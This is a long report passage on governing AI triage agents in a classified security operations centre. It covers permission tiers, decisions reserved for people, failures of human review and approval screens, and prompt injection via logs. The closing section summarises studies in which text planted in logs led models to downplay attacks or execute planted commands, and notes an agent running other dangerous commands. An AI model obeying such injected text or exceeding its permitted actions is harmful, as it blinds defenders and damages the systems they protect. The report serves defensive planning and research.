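| Typical actions | Gather evidence, group alerts, draft reports, escalate | Close alerts of tested types | Isolate an ordinary workstation, end a login session, block a USB port | Isolate a mission system, disable a privileged account, delete records |
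| Undo | Nothing to undo | Possible while the logs exist | Possible within minutes, and staff have practised it | Impossible, slow or only partial |
| Mission | Any, since the agent only reads | No mission system involved | No mission system involved | A mission system, or unknown |
| Time | Any | Any | Too short for a person to decide | Enough for a person to decide, or any other test points here |
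| Evidence | None needed | Records show a harmless explanation, and no search failed | Two independent records show malicious activity | The person weighs it |
| Authority | The SOC's standing permission to read logs | SOC manager, for each alert type | System owner, in writing and in advance | The official responsible for that decision |

Under this rule, the agent may not take a decision just because it is urgent. A person still makes urgent decisions about mission systems, and the SOC has to find ways to reach that person faster.

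The agent should never need permission to escalate. Its general permission to gather evidence should cover only logs and records that the SOC already holds. Copying a computer's memory can slow it down, scanning old equipment can crash it, and reading someone's email may need legal approval, so each of these actions needs its own entry in the table.

Test results determine which alert types the agent may close. Alerts about administrators, suspected insiders and the SOC's own tools should stay with analysts however well the agent does in testing, because the people behind such alerts may be able to edit the records that would make the activity look harmless. The SOC has to audit closures before it discards the logs, since nobody can properly reinvestigate an alert once the logs are gone.

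Containment with a person on the loop takes the most preparation. Each advance permission should specify the action, the machines it covers, the evidence required and who is watching. The agent should leave an isolated machine switched on to preserve its memory. If nobody has confirmed or reversed the isolation after, say, 30 minutes, the software should call the next person on a list. A person counts as "on the loop" only if they're on duty and able to reverse the action, so a manager who will read the log the next morning doesn't qualify.

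Eight kinds of decision should always go to a person first:

| Decision | Why a person decides | What the agent can prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating a mission system | The cost falls on an operation that the logs don't show | Options, and what each would cut off |
| Disabling a privileged account | It may stop services or lock out the staff who make repairs | A list of services that use the account |
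| Suppressing a detection rule | Future alerts would reach neither the agent nor an auditor | The rule's record of real and false alerts |
| Deleting records | It destroys evidence | The records and their retention dates |
| Moving data across the boundary | Nobody can recall the data | The files and their classification markings |
| Accusing an insider | Logs rarely show intent, and an accusation can end a career | A timeline without conclusions about motive |
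| Declaring an incident | It can start legal duties and involve other agencies | A draft declaration with the evidence |
| Accepting a risk | An official has to answer for the outcome | A statement of what would stay exposed, and for how long |

Suppressing detection rules is better left to people, though it is the most tempting of these decisions to automate. An agent that has closed 500 false alerts from one rule may sensibly recommend turning the rule off. But that would prevent anyone from investigating the activity the rule detects, and an audit of closed alerts would not catch the mistake. CISA also tells defenders to look for disabled security tools as one sign of an AI-driven intrusion. It is safer for the agent to propose a narrow exception, an engineer to approve it, and staff to run a seeded attack to check that the rule still works.

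Privileged accounts are the hardest case because the decision to lock one is both risky and urgent. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) describes an intruder who steals an administrator's credentials and uses them to move to another machine. The SOC wipes the first machine and thinks it has finished, but the credentials still work because the organisation hesitated to lock the account and disrupt the services that depend on it. The remedy is to set up a reserve administrator account in advance, keep an up-to-date list of what each account runs, and have a duty officer who can approve the lockout by phone.

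### Three alerts worked through

These three alerts are invented, but each resembles something that a SOC on a classified network could expect to see.

| | Repeated mail logins | Unauthorised USB device on a classified workstation | Suspicious process on a server supporting a live operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo | The SOC can reopen the alert | The SOC can reconnect the workstation | The SOC can reconnect the server, but the operation can't recover the lost time |
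| Mission | None | None, according to the inventory | An operation that runs until 05:00 |
| Time | Hours | Seconds to minutes | Minutes |
| Evidence | The logins came from the user's own computer | The device isn't in the register, and a program ran from it | An unknown program has administrator rights and is contacting two other servers |
| Authority | SOC manager | System owner and security office, in advance | The operation's commander |
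| Result | Agent closes the alert, subject to audit | Agent isolates the workstation, and people do the rest | Commander decides |

In the mail login example, a user's account has logged in to the mail server seven times in three minutes from one internal address. The agent looks up the address and finds that it belongs to the user's own computer, whose logs show a mail program that kept losing its connection and reconnecting. If this alert type has passed its tests, the agent closes the alert and records both findings for the auditor.

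If the address belongs to a computer in a building where the user doesn't work, the agent escalates the alert. It may also end the session. An honest user can log in again within seconds, but so can an intruder who has the password, so an analyst has to decide quickly whether to disable the account. If the account belongs to an administrator, the agent may not close the alert, wherever the computer is.

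The USB alert comes from a workstation in a planning office, and the device's serial number is not in the register of approved drives. The agent checks who was logged in, which files moved in either direction, whether any program started from the drive, and whether the same serial number has appeared on other machines. The last check matters because infected drives can reach many machines before anyone notices, as they did in Japan's Middle Army. When the agent finds that a program did run, it has two independent records, the missing registration and the program log, and isolates the workstation.

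Isolating the machine stops malware from spreading over the network, but someone could still pocket the drive within a minute, so the agent also has to alert the security officer nearest to the room. People then decide whether to question the user, wipe the machine or declare an incident. The security office should agree to automatic isolation in advance, because the user will know from it that someone has noticed. If investigators already suspect that user, they may prefer to keep watching, and they need a way to exempt the machine without explaining why to the whole SOC.

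The agent shouldn't close this alert even if the files on the drive are harmless, because connecting an unregistered drive breaks the rules and a person has to deal with that. If the workstation had been on the list of mission systems, the agent would have left it connected and called the duty officer.

The third alert, at 02:40, is for an unfamiliar program running with administrator rights on a server that passes aircraft positions to a headquarters. The agent moves the alert to the top of the queue, calls the duty officer and keeps investigating. It finds that someone used an administrator's account to start the program remotely from an ordinary office workstation. That workstation may qualify for automatic isolation, but the server does not.

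By the time the duty officer reaches the commander, the agent has drafted four options with the likely consequences of each. Staff could isolate the server now and lose the aircraft positions, switch to a spare server that may also be infected, block every connection except those the operation needs, or watch the program closely until 05:00. The commander could reasonably choose any of them, depending on where the aircraft are, which the logs don't record. The decision stays with the commander because the agent lacks that information and has no authority to accept the risk.

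This works only if someone has made the arrangements beforehand. Louis Eichenbaum of the security company ColorTokens told Zurier that the practical lesson of the FBI's new Countershift programme is to decide in advance who has the authority to act. For this server, that means a phone number that someone answers at night, a deputy who takes over if the commander doesn't respond within five minutes, and a rehearsal of all four options.

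### Hermann and Eubank on autonomy

Brian Hermann, a senior official who buys cyber systems for the US Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), has long wanted to automate 75% to 80% of a defensive cyber operator's daily work, MeriTalk reported from the TechNet Cyber conference in June. He also argued that automation that "has to have the man in the loop" won't be enough against adversaries who use AI, and that AI tools should make some defensive decisions on the spot.

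Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads US Army Cyber Command, told a conference in August that "We have not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf", according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*.

Eubank is willing to use agents. In April his command set up Task Force Lexington, a team of eight to ten soldiers and civilians under a lieutenant colonel, to build agents for particular jobs, including the work of host analysts, who look for intruders on individual computers. After about 45 days, the team had agents imitating human workflows. By August the command had 17 "agentic mission elements", which DefenseScoop describes as searching the Defense Department's network every day. Each day the group decides which limits to apply to the agents and asks which risks a person should answer for and which an agent could,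 though so far it has always chosen a person.

The task force avoids the big companies' most advanced models because of their cost and the lack of AI governance. Eubank gave no error rates, and it is unclear from the public account whether the agents work on classified parts of the network.

Eubank and Hermann disagree less than their quotations suggest, because Eubank was describing "right now, today" and Hermann was describing a goal. Hermann also said that the department isn't ready to let AI make defensive decisions by itself at scale. Officials first need to know how to accredit such decisions (formally approve them as safe enough) and how to stop an adversary from poisoning or hijacking the AI. He expects people to approve AI-written response rules at first, then to let some take effect immediately once they trust them. He also doesn't want fewer staff.

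Hermann's 75–80% target is also less radical than it sounds, because a SOC could probably reach it using only the two left-hand columns of the table, under the supervision that Eubank describes. Routine work consists mostly of gathering evidence, writing reports and closing harmless alerts. In the earlier example, an agent that performed like AIDA would close 98.7% of alerts without acting on any machine.

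The main disagreement is over whether an agent should act on the network without approval. The argument for Hermann's position is that attackers may not wait for that approval. But containment triggered by a false alarm does damage that a false alarm left in a queue does not, and an intruder may also trick the agent into isolating a machine. Eubank's principle still allows some automatic containment, because an officer who permits it in advance can remain responsible for the risk. That officer must understand what they are signing and be able to withdraw the permission.

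Isolating one ordinary workstation is a reasonable first action to give the agent, since a mistake will usually do no more than annoy the user. Hermann's later step, in which AI-written rules take effect without review, should wait. A rule can apply to thousands of machines, so a badly written one could block them all before the person on the loop has read it.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects a planned national "cyber shield" to need agents reliable and explainable enough to make significant changes in real time, according to Computer Weekly. Yet the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* opens with a maxim from the security researcher Halvar Flake, that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' are political. To change a server, defenders need the agreement of everyone who depends on it.

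### The speed argument, and whether it survives an air gap

The case for faster containment grew stronger on 30 November, when CISA issued its alert on agentic offensive frameworks. These are programs, such as ARTEX and Cairn, that use language models to automate stages of an attack. CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving them at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure. The frameworks use familiar techniques against familiar weaknesses, but work faster and against more targets. *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) concludes, as many vendors do, that an intrusion that goes from first access to stolen data in minutes leaves no time for a purely human response.

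MalwareTech disagrees. Fast automated attacks are decades old, and in 2003 the SQL Slammer worm doubled its number of victims every 8.5 seconds. CrowdStrike found that in 2025 criminals took an average of 29 minutes, and as little as 27 seconds, to get from their first foothold to another machine or to higher privileges. But the average had been falling since before ChatGPT launched. MalwareTech also wrote in September that AI-automated attacks were still extremely rare, but CISA's alert has since made that claim out of date.

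His other argument is stronger. In many organisations the SOC can't disconnect anything itself, so most of the delay comes after triage, while other departments discuss what to do. Faster triage does little to shorten that discussion. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems, whom Zorz quotes, agrees that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline takes an hour.

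The table shows how much, using Elastic's figures for triage (30 minutes for a person and three for its agents) and Roth's figure of an hour for an unprepared decision. The five minutes for a prepared decision and the one minute for automatic containment are assumptions.

| Who investigates | Who contains | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Person | People, unprepared | 90 minutes |
| Agent | People, unprepared | 63 minutes |
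| Person | Person, from a prepared list | 35 minutes |
| Agent | Person, from a prepared list | 8 minutes |
| Agent | Agent, with advance permission | 4 minutes |

Only the arrangements in the last two rows are faster than the 29-minute average, and none is faster than 27 seconds. Preparing the decision in advance saves 55 minutes, and then removing the person saves another four. For most intrusions, then, speed is a better reason for advance planning than for autonomy. Some vendors sell roughly the arrangement in the fourth row. Merlin Cyber told AFCEA that its system has a person authorise each action from a predefined set, and that it cut the time from detection to response from hours to under five minutes in a federal laboratory. The company doesn't specify whether the five minutes include waiting for the person's authorisation.

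Much of the danger CISA describes also depends on the internet. Its first recommendation is to reduce the number of systems exposed to the internet, and an air-gapped network has none. CISA warns that the frameworks may connect to outside services while they steal data, but behind an air gap those connections fail and leave a trace in the logs. Attackers also can't control an intrusion in real time. GoldenJackal, for example, had to wait for someone to carry a USB drive across the gap. A SOC facing that kind of espionage usually has time to ask a person before acting.

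Malware that spreads by itself needs no instructions from outside the network. WannaCry moved between computers on the same network without human help, and a similar worm on a classified wide-area network could reach other bases within minutes. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses that attackers exploit with AI. Isolated networks may be especially vulnerable to worms because they may keep such weaknesses for months after the rest of the world has fixed them.

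An attacker's AI framework might even run inside the air-gapped network. The NCSC told organisations that attackers combine these frameworks with cheap, capable open models. A small model fits on an ordinary USB drive and would run slowly on most office computers, but the SOC's own AI server has the hardware it needs. CISA describes no attack of this kind, but the possibility is a good reason to watch that server as closely as any mission system.

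The case for automatic containment is strongest on a classified wide-area network, where a worm can reach many machines and the analysts may be hundreds of miles away. An agent there should have advance permission to isolate ordinary workstations when it sees one machine trying to infect others. In a staffed enclave with a dozen computers, a person can approve the isolation in a minute or pull out the cable, so letting the agent act alone has little benefit.

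The decision is harder for an enclave that nobody staffs at night, because automatic containment is most useful there but no one is on the loop. The mission test can help. If nobody is using the workstations at night, isolating all of them barely affects the mission. The simplest precaution is to switch them off when the last person leaves. If some must stay on, the system owner can permit broader isolation during those hours, as long as an on-call officer gets the alarm and can reach the site to reverse the isolation.

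## Keeping human review effective

Analysts who approve an agent's actions or check the alerts it has closed protect the network only if they would notice a mistake. Review can stop working without anyone realising, because the software still records approvals and most of the agent's verdicts are right. Analysts may accept the agent's verdict too readily, approve requests without reading them, see only the evidence the agent chose, or lose the skill to investigate without the agent.

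Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people who work in SOCs at 17 organisations. As they hand more work to language models, their main concern is shifting from false alarms to attacks missed because they rely too much on the models.

### Agreeing with the agent

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated recommendation and discount evidence against it. The most relevant experiment is Microsoft's test of its own agent for sorting suspicious emails. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) randomly assigned 167 professional security analysts to three groups, which judged queues of 25 emails. One group worked without the agent, another saw its verdicts and reasons, and the third got the emails in the agent's order but didn't know an agent was involved.

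The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted two in each queue by labelling one attack harmless and one harmless email malicious. Each wrong verdict came with a plausible reason.

| Agent's verdict | Errors by analysts without the agent | Errors by analysts who saw the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 18% | 12% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 48% | 54% |
| "Not malicious", correct | 35% | 14% |
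| "Not malicious", wrong | 17% | 46% |

When the agent called an attack harmless, analysts who saw that verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts working alone. They didn't defer in the same way to "malicious" verdicts, where the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

A SOC on a classified network should improve its review of closed alerts instead of dropping it, because a missed attack would do more harm there than at a typical company. Bono concludes that analysts needn't review emails the agent considers harmless, since they mostly agree with it anyway. That may be sensible for a company with thousands of reported emails, but the analysts still caught 54% of the attacks the agent had mislabelled as harmless.

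Automation bias can be strong even in people with good reason to care about the task. The effect was large among Bono's participants, who were professionals doing a familiar task for performance pay. However, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of the bias when experts did work that matched their real jobs. Military training may also help. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy followed wrong AI advice on an easy identification task an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the general public.

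Attacks were also fairly common in Bono's queues. They may be thousands of times rarer among the alerts an agent has closed, and that rarity makes reviewers worse at spotting them. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) calls this the prevalence effect, in which people who rarely see a real case become more inclined to answer "no".

Automation bias is hard to detect from ordinary records, as one field study shows. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), Banstola, Irving and colleagues let six experienced analysts at a university SOC use a locally hosted agent, then compared its drafts with the reports the analysts filed. Across 108 tickets, the analysts kept at least some of the draft's text 91% of the time but agreed with its verdict only 67% of the time. The researchers see such corrections as some reassurance that the analysts were not trusting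 the agent blindly.

But the published counts imply that analysts made the verdict less serious in 34 of the 36 cases where they changed it, and didn't change any of the agent's 38 "benign" verdicts. All 38 alerts may have been harmless, as most alerts are, but automation bias would produce the same pattern.

An override rate near zero for "harmless" verdicts is a warning sign, but not proof, that analysts are accepting them without checking. To find out, the SOC has to test analysts with verdicts it knows are wrong. It can attach a false "harmless" verdict and a plausible reason to seeded attacks, and give the same attacks to other analysts without a verdict. With 50 reviews of each kind, a gap as large as Bono's would mean about 23 missed attacks with the verdict and 8 or 9 without it. Analysts should learn the true answer soon afterwards. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They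 Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people given the correct answers adjusted how much they relied on a language model to match its reliability.

### Approving without reading

Approval fatigue sets in when people see so many requests that they stop examining them. In the largest recent experiment, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission to run commands. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the requests. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

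Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with an automatic check, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so security analysts may do better. The fall during a session is still a reason to limit the number of requests.

A short session doesn't guarantee careful decisions, however. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its assigned task. Participants who decided on every action approved 40% of the out-of-scope actions. Another group could set rules in advance, but chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about. Some of these actions, such as phoning an airport to confirm a flight, looked helpful, so approving them wasn't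 always careless. A SOC that requires human approval still needs a clear rule about what the agent may do.

A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, because most requests are safe. Decision times are more informative. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), volunteers took a median of 16 seconds to decide on a short request and 33 to 39 seconds when the screen showed the full history. An analyst who approves requests in three seconds, approves ten in a row, or gets much faster towards the end of a shift is probably not reading them. The centre can confirm this by adding test requests that the analyst should refuse.

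Software that learns from past approvals can turn approvals given out of fatigue into permanent permissions. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference. The software therefore shouldn't automatically grant a standing permission after, say, twenty quick approvals.

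### Seeing only what the agent found

An analyst can read a report carefully and still miss an attack if the agent left out the important record. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a roughly comparable experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. They missed omissions about as often as false statements.

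At the university SOC, analysts wanted to see the source of each claim. They hardly used the agent during its first four weeks, when it presented its search results as text. The researchers then had the software take a screenshot of each page the agent consulted. In the last four weeks of the study, analysts used the agent on 48% of tickets. Other changes may have contributed to the increase, but analysts kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of the later reports.

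Screenshots protect against invented evidence, because the language model writes the text but cannot create the image. In one case, the agent named a suspicious web address that was in neither the alert nor any search result, and an analyst discovered this only by asking where it had come from. But screenshots cannot show a search the agent never ran. On 12 tickets, analysts had to identify a device, user or piece of network traffic by hand because the agent's tools had found nothing.

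Human review may be ineffective if reviewers never search beyond the agent's evidence. The SIEM can count the queries reviewers run themselves during a review. The SOC can also test reviewers by removing a key record from a draft and checking whether they notice. Some reviews need no extra search, so the query count is more useful for comparing teams or months than as a target for individuals.

### Losing the skill to investigate

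An analyst who never investigates without the agent may eventually be unable to tell when it is wrong, or to work when it is offline. The evidence for this comes mostly from other occupations. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the share of unassisted procedures in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Critics point out that the patients seen before and after the change differed in ways that affect detection, and that other measures didn't decline significantly.

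The same paper also cites aviation research that is older but more established. In that research, automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. An analyst needs similar skills when an agent's report looks plausible but is wrong.

*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) argues that automating entry-level work removes the tasks on which beginners learn. In the field study at the university SOC, only analysts with at least six months' experience had access to the agent, so the study can't show whether someone trained with it from the first day would become a competent reviewer. Towards the end of the study, one of these analysts said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion" (the researchers' name for the agent).

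The clearest sign that analysts are losing skill is that they miss a growing share of the seeded attacks they investigate without the agent. Earlier hints are that they take longer on manual tickets and that a backlog builds up whenever the agent is down.

### Fitting the assistant to existing work

Analysts are more likely to check an assistant properly if they understand what it does. *Non-Disruptive Disruption* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, February 2026) describes a six-month project to build one with its users. Two graduate students joined a corporate SOC, handled alerts for a month, and worked with the incident-response and vulnerability-management teams. They and the analysts built tools for finding the cause of an incident, locating computers that had stopped reporting to the SOC, and writing database queries.

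Nobody had asked for the query tool, and the students saw the need for it only when they did the work and struggled with the SIEM's query language. The SIEM's vendor launched its own AI query tool, but that tool couldn't use data the vendor had no permission to see. The SOC's version could draw on internal documents, and the analysts valued it highly. An air-gapped SOC will probably face the same problem with any tool designed by people who have never seen its data.

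Building the tools also disrupted work. The query tool needed written examples of how analysts investigated, but the analysts had mostly not written these down. They were willing to help but kept putting off the writing until the SOC's director required it. Some analysts didn't know how to use the first versions or what data the tools could reach, so the students had to redesign the screens. Work on the tool for locating silent computers slowed after text messages replaced regular meetings.

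A month after the students left, two of the three analysts contacted said they still used the tools. One said they used them "when we need to use it", which the researchers took as a sign that the tools helped analysts without making them dependent. This evidence is encouraging but limited, and the study didn't measure accuracy or time saved. A classified SOC can copy the method by having a cleared engineer work the alert queue before building anything, and by scheduling time for analysts to write down what they know.

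### How many analysts the review needs

The agent in the earlier example escalates 127 alerts a day. In the first university trial, analysts took an average of 13.1 minutes to investigate a ticket by hand, so

127 × 13.1 ÷ 60 ≈ 27.7 analyst-hours a day

That average comes from only eight tickets, and the analyst had already seen the agent's work on four of them. The other four took an average of 15.9 minutes. With the agent's help, all eight took an average of 8.5 minutes.

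| How the analyst works | Minutes per alert | Hours at 127 a day | Hours at 254 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, average of all tickets | 13.1 | 27.7 | 55.5 |
| By hand, without having seen the agent's work | 15.9 | 33.7 | 67.3 |
| With the agent | 8.5 | 18.0 | 36.0 |

A SOC should plan for at least 13.1 minutes per escalated alert until it has its own measurements. Each of these alerts arrives with the agent's report, but the 8.5-minute figure is based on the assumption that analysts rely on the agent's searches, so it would leave them little time to look for anything the agent missed.

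If an analyst spends six hours of an eight-hour shift investigating, 27.7 hours of investigation a day takes five shifts. Covering those shifts all year takes about nine people, each working 220 days. When the volume doubles, the SOC needs ten shifts a day and about 17 people, and it can't quickly find eight more with the right clearance.

Now suppose that one analyst works alone at night and a third of the alerts arrive during that shift. The analyst gets 42 alerts, which need 9.2 hours, but has time for only 27. The other 15 wait until morning. If the volume doubles, 85 alerts arrive and 58 wait. Trying to finish all 85 would leave the analyst about four minutes for each, yet the records would show every alert as reviewed. An isolated network may be quieter at night, so the SOC should use its own hourly counts.

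These figures don't include checks on closed alerts. Reinvestigating 100 closed alerts a day at 13.1 minutes each would add almost 22 hours of daily work, which few SOCs could spare.

The best way to reduce the load is to fix whatever causes the false escalations, which make up 117 of the 127. Halving them would save about 13 hours a day. The SOC can rewrite noisy detection rules, group duplicate alerts, or give the agent access to a record it lacks. Telling the agent to escalate less would also shorten the queue, but it would probably raise the miss rate.

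Reviewers also dismiss real attacks. At the 85–90% detection rate Begimher and colleagues give for analysts, reviewers will wrongly dismiss between 1.0 and 1.5 of the roughly 9.7 attack-related alerts the agent escalates each day. The agent misses only 0.31 a day. A simulation in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) gives a similar result. Reviewing every alert instead of 12% cut the chance of a false alarm from 12.6% to 0.7%, but it also cut detection from 97.1% to 88.5% because of the simulation's assumption that analysts miss one attack in ten. A SOC should therefore audit some of the alerts analysts dismiss, as well as those the agent closes.

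### Designing the approval screen

The information on an approval screen greatly affects people's decisions. Hossain and colleagues divided 80 unpaid volunteers among four versions of a screen. Each person decided whether to approve 12 requests from an office assistant, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one, the user had allowed the assistant to send an auditor only summary totals, but the attached file contained the full invoices.

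| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact action, user's instructions and full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly helped, though participants found the fuller screens more tiring. The benefit of the last arrangement over the plain history could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, participants approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

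For a SOC, the screen for isolating a workstation could show these items in order:

1. The exact command, the machine it affects and how to undo it, taken from the system that will run the command and not from the agent's description.
2. The permission that covers the action, in its original wording.
3. The evidence, with a link from each claim to the original log entry.
4. The searches that found nothing, and the log sources that were unavailable.
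5. The likely effect, such as "This will disconnect the planning office's only printer server".
6. The agent's verdict, which stays hidden until the analyst has entered their own.

The approval should apply only to the action on the screen. If the agent changes the target machine afterwards, it has to ask again.

The reason for hiding the verdict is that people over-rely on an AI less when they decide before seeing its recommendation, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026). *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that users dislike working this way. It also takes more time, though perhaps less than managers fear. In Bono's trial, showing analysts the agent's verdicts and explanations produced 17% of the productivity gain, and the other 83% came from having them look only at the emails the agent had flagged.

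The method matters most for closed alerts, because Bono's analysts deferred to the agent on those. Analysts who review closed alerts in a separate folder already know the verdict, so the SOC should mix a few of them, along with seeded attacks, into the ordinary queue without labels. Each one adds about 13 minutes of work, and if the mix contains too many attacks, analysts may start to mistake harmless alerts for attacks.

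After the analyst has answered, the explanation should help them test the verdict. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) tested four kinds of explanation on 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Accuracy was 65% with only a confidence bar, 71% with a written reason, 78% with an explanation of what would change the verdict, and 82% with a confidence bar and an optional written reason. Explaining what would change the verdict took the most effort, and novices sometimes accepted written reasons uncritically. The study was small and used simulated alerts, so a SOC should test its own screen.

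Rejecting an agent's recommendation should also be as easy as approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people who checked AI suggestions and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. If approval takes one click and rejection requires a written explanation, the design encourages reviewers to approve. Requiring one sentence for either choice makes the effort more equal, but it slows down every decision.

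### Second reviewers, limits and manual shifts

For serious actions, such as disabling a privileged account, a second person should decide without seeing the first person's answer. Two reviewers who each missed 46% of the agent's errors would together miss about 21% if their mistakes were independent. In practice they would miss more, because people who have the same training and look for the same rare events tend to make the same mistakes. A second review doubles the staff time and delays the action, so it isn't worth doing for actions on ordinary workstations.

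An analyst working alone at night has no second reviewer in the room. A colleague at home can't open the classified evidence, so either someone has to come in or a duty officer elsewhere on site has to do the review. If the SOC is connected to others over a classified wide-area network, one in another time zone could do it instead.

Limits on approvals per hour should be based on how long a proper decision takes. At 13.1 minutes per alert, an analyst can investigate four or five an hour, so someone who completes 20 is mostly accepting the agent's work. For short requests to contain a machine, a SOC might start with a limit of ten an hour and adjust it using seeded requests. A limit can delay containment during a real attack, when many valid requests may arrive at once. The software should never approve the excess automatically. When an analyst reaches the limit, it should call in another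 person, and the shift lead should be able to approve one action for a named group of machines.

Regular manual work keeps skills in use and shows how well analysts perform without the agent. If analysts worked one escalated alert in ten by hand, taking 13.1 minutes each instead of 8.5, it would add about one hour of work a day. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) describes the same trade-off: keeping less skilled workers involved lowers output now but builds their skill. Whole manual shifts are better practice for an outage, because analysts also have to manage the queue. Beginners should do more of these shifts and also work through realistic attack scenarios. *Toss If Perishable* (2026) found that relying on set procedures can hold back analysts' reasoning, and that skill with a particular tool fades when they stop using it.

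### When nobody answers

Every request needs a time limit and a rule for what happens when it runs out. Without these, a request can sit unseen while the agent waits, or a programmer's default can determine the outcome.

An escalated alert that nobody reviews should stay open and move up the queue. If unreviewed alerts closed automatically after eight hours, the night shift in the example would have 15 alerts a night close without review. Leaving them open gives the day shift more than three hours of extra work, but it lets managers see the shortage.

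If nobody on the call list answers a containment request, the system owner's written permission should determine what happens next. The owner may accept isolation as the default for an ordinary workstation, but on a mission system the agent should take no action and the alarm should continue until someone responds. Waiting may give an intruder more time, so the SOC should count every expired request and rehearse the call list at night. If requests keep expiring on the same shift, that shift doesn't have enough people to supervise the agent.

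## Limiting what a manipulated or faulty agent can do

Reviewers will miss some of an agent's mistakes, so a SOC also has to limit the damage those mistakes can do. Attackers may cause some of them, because they can write text that the agent reads.

### Attackers can write in the logs

Anyone who can name a file, send an email or type a username into a login screen can put text into a log, and an agent that investigates the resulting alert will read it. Prompt injection means placing text in data that an AI system reads so that the system follows the attacker's instructions. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also calls it agent hijacking.

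On a connected network, a stranger can plant such text by sending traffic to a public website. Behind an air gap, the writer has to be an insider, an intruder already on the network, or the author of a file that staff carried in. Far fewer people can do this, but they include the insiders and intruders the SOC is there to catch.

*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) lists three likely results. The agent's report may repeat the attacker's version of events, the agent may use tools unrelated to the investigation, or invented evidence may reach an analyst who trusts the report because the rest of it is accurate.

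Filtering has not solved the problem, because a language model has no built-in way to tell instructions from data. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* compares prompt injection with an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. (A rule that looks for this older attack produced the furniture seller's "drop table" alerts.) Programmers can prevent the older attack by sending the text to the database separately from the command, but a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next.

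David C, a technical director at Britain's NCSC, thinks there may never be a complete fix. He advises limiting what a successful attack can achieve and warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can keep rewording the text.

### How often planted text works

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, ran the test closest to alert triage. They gave GPT-4o-mini synthetic log entries and asked it to classify each one, summarise it or recommend a response. Each test included 120 entries that described attacks and contained planted text. An attempt succeeded if the model called the attack harmless, played it down in the summary or recommended doing nothing. The table gives average success rates across four kinds of planted text.

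| Defence | Classifying | Summarising | Recommending | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 38% | 21% | 27% |
| Marking log fields as untrusted data | 8% | 31% | 13% | 17% |
| Marking fields and removing suspicious phrases | 11% | 19% | 9% | 13% |
| Marking fields and allowing only a few fixed answers | 12% | 16% | 8% | 12% |

These averages understate the danger because two of the four kinds of text rarely or never worked, and a competent attacker would avoid them. The most effective kind corrupted 96% of summaries without defences and 38% when the model could give only fixed answers. The corrupted summaries produced without defences omitted or downplayed the attack but never explicitly called the activity benign, so software that checked only for a "benign" label would have detected none of them.

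GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and had no tools in this test. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as agents that read cloud logs and could run commands to fix problems. The share of runs in which a model carried out a command planted in the logs ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2% for Llama 3.3 70B. When the models were told to investigate but not to fix anything, Llama still carried out the planted command in 30.0% of runs, and the other seven did so in less than 2%.

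Recognising an attack didn't guarantee safe behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the planted text in 72% of runs and never carried out the planted command, yet it ran some other dangerous command in 19% of runs.

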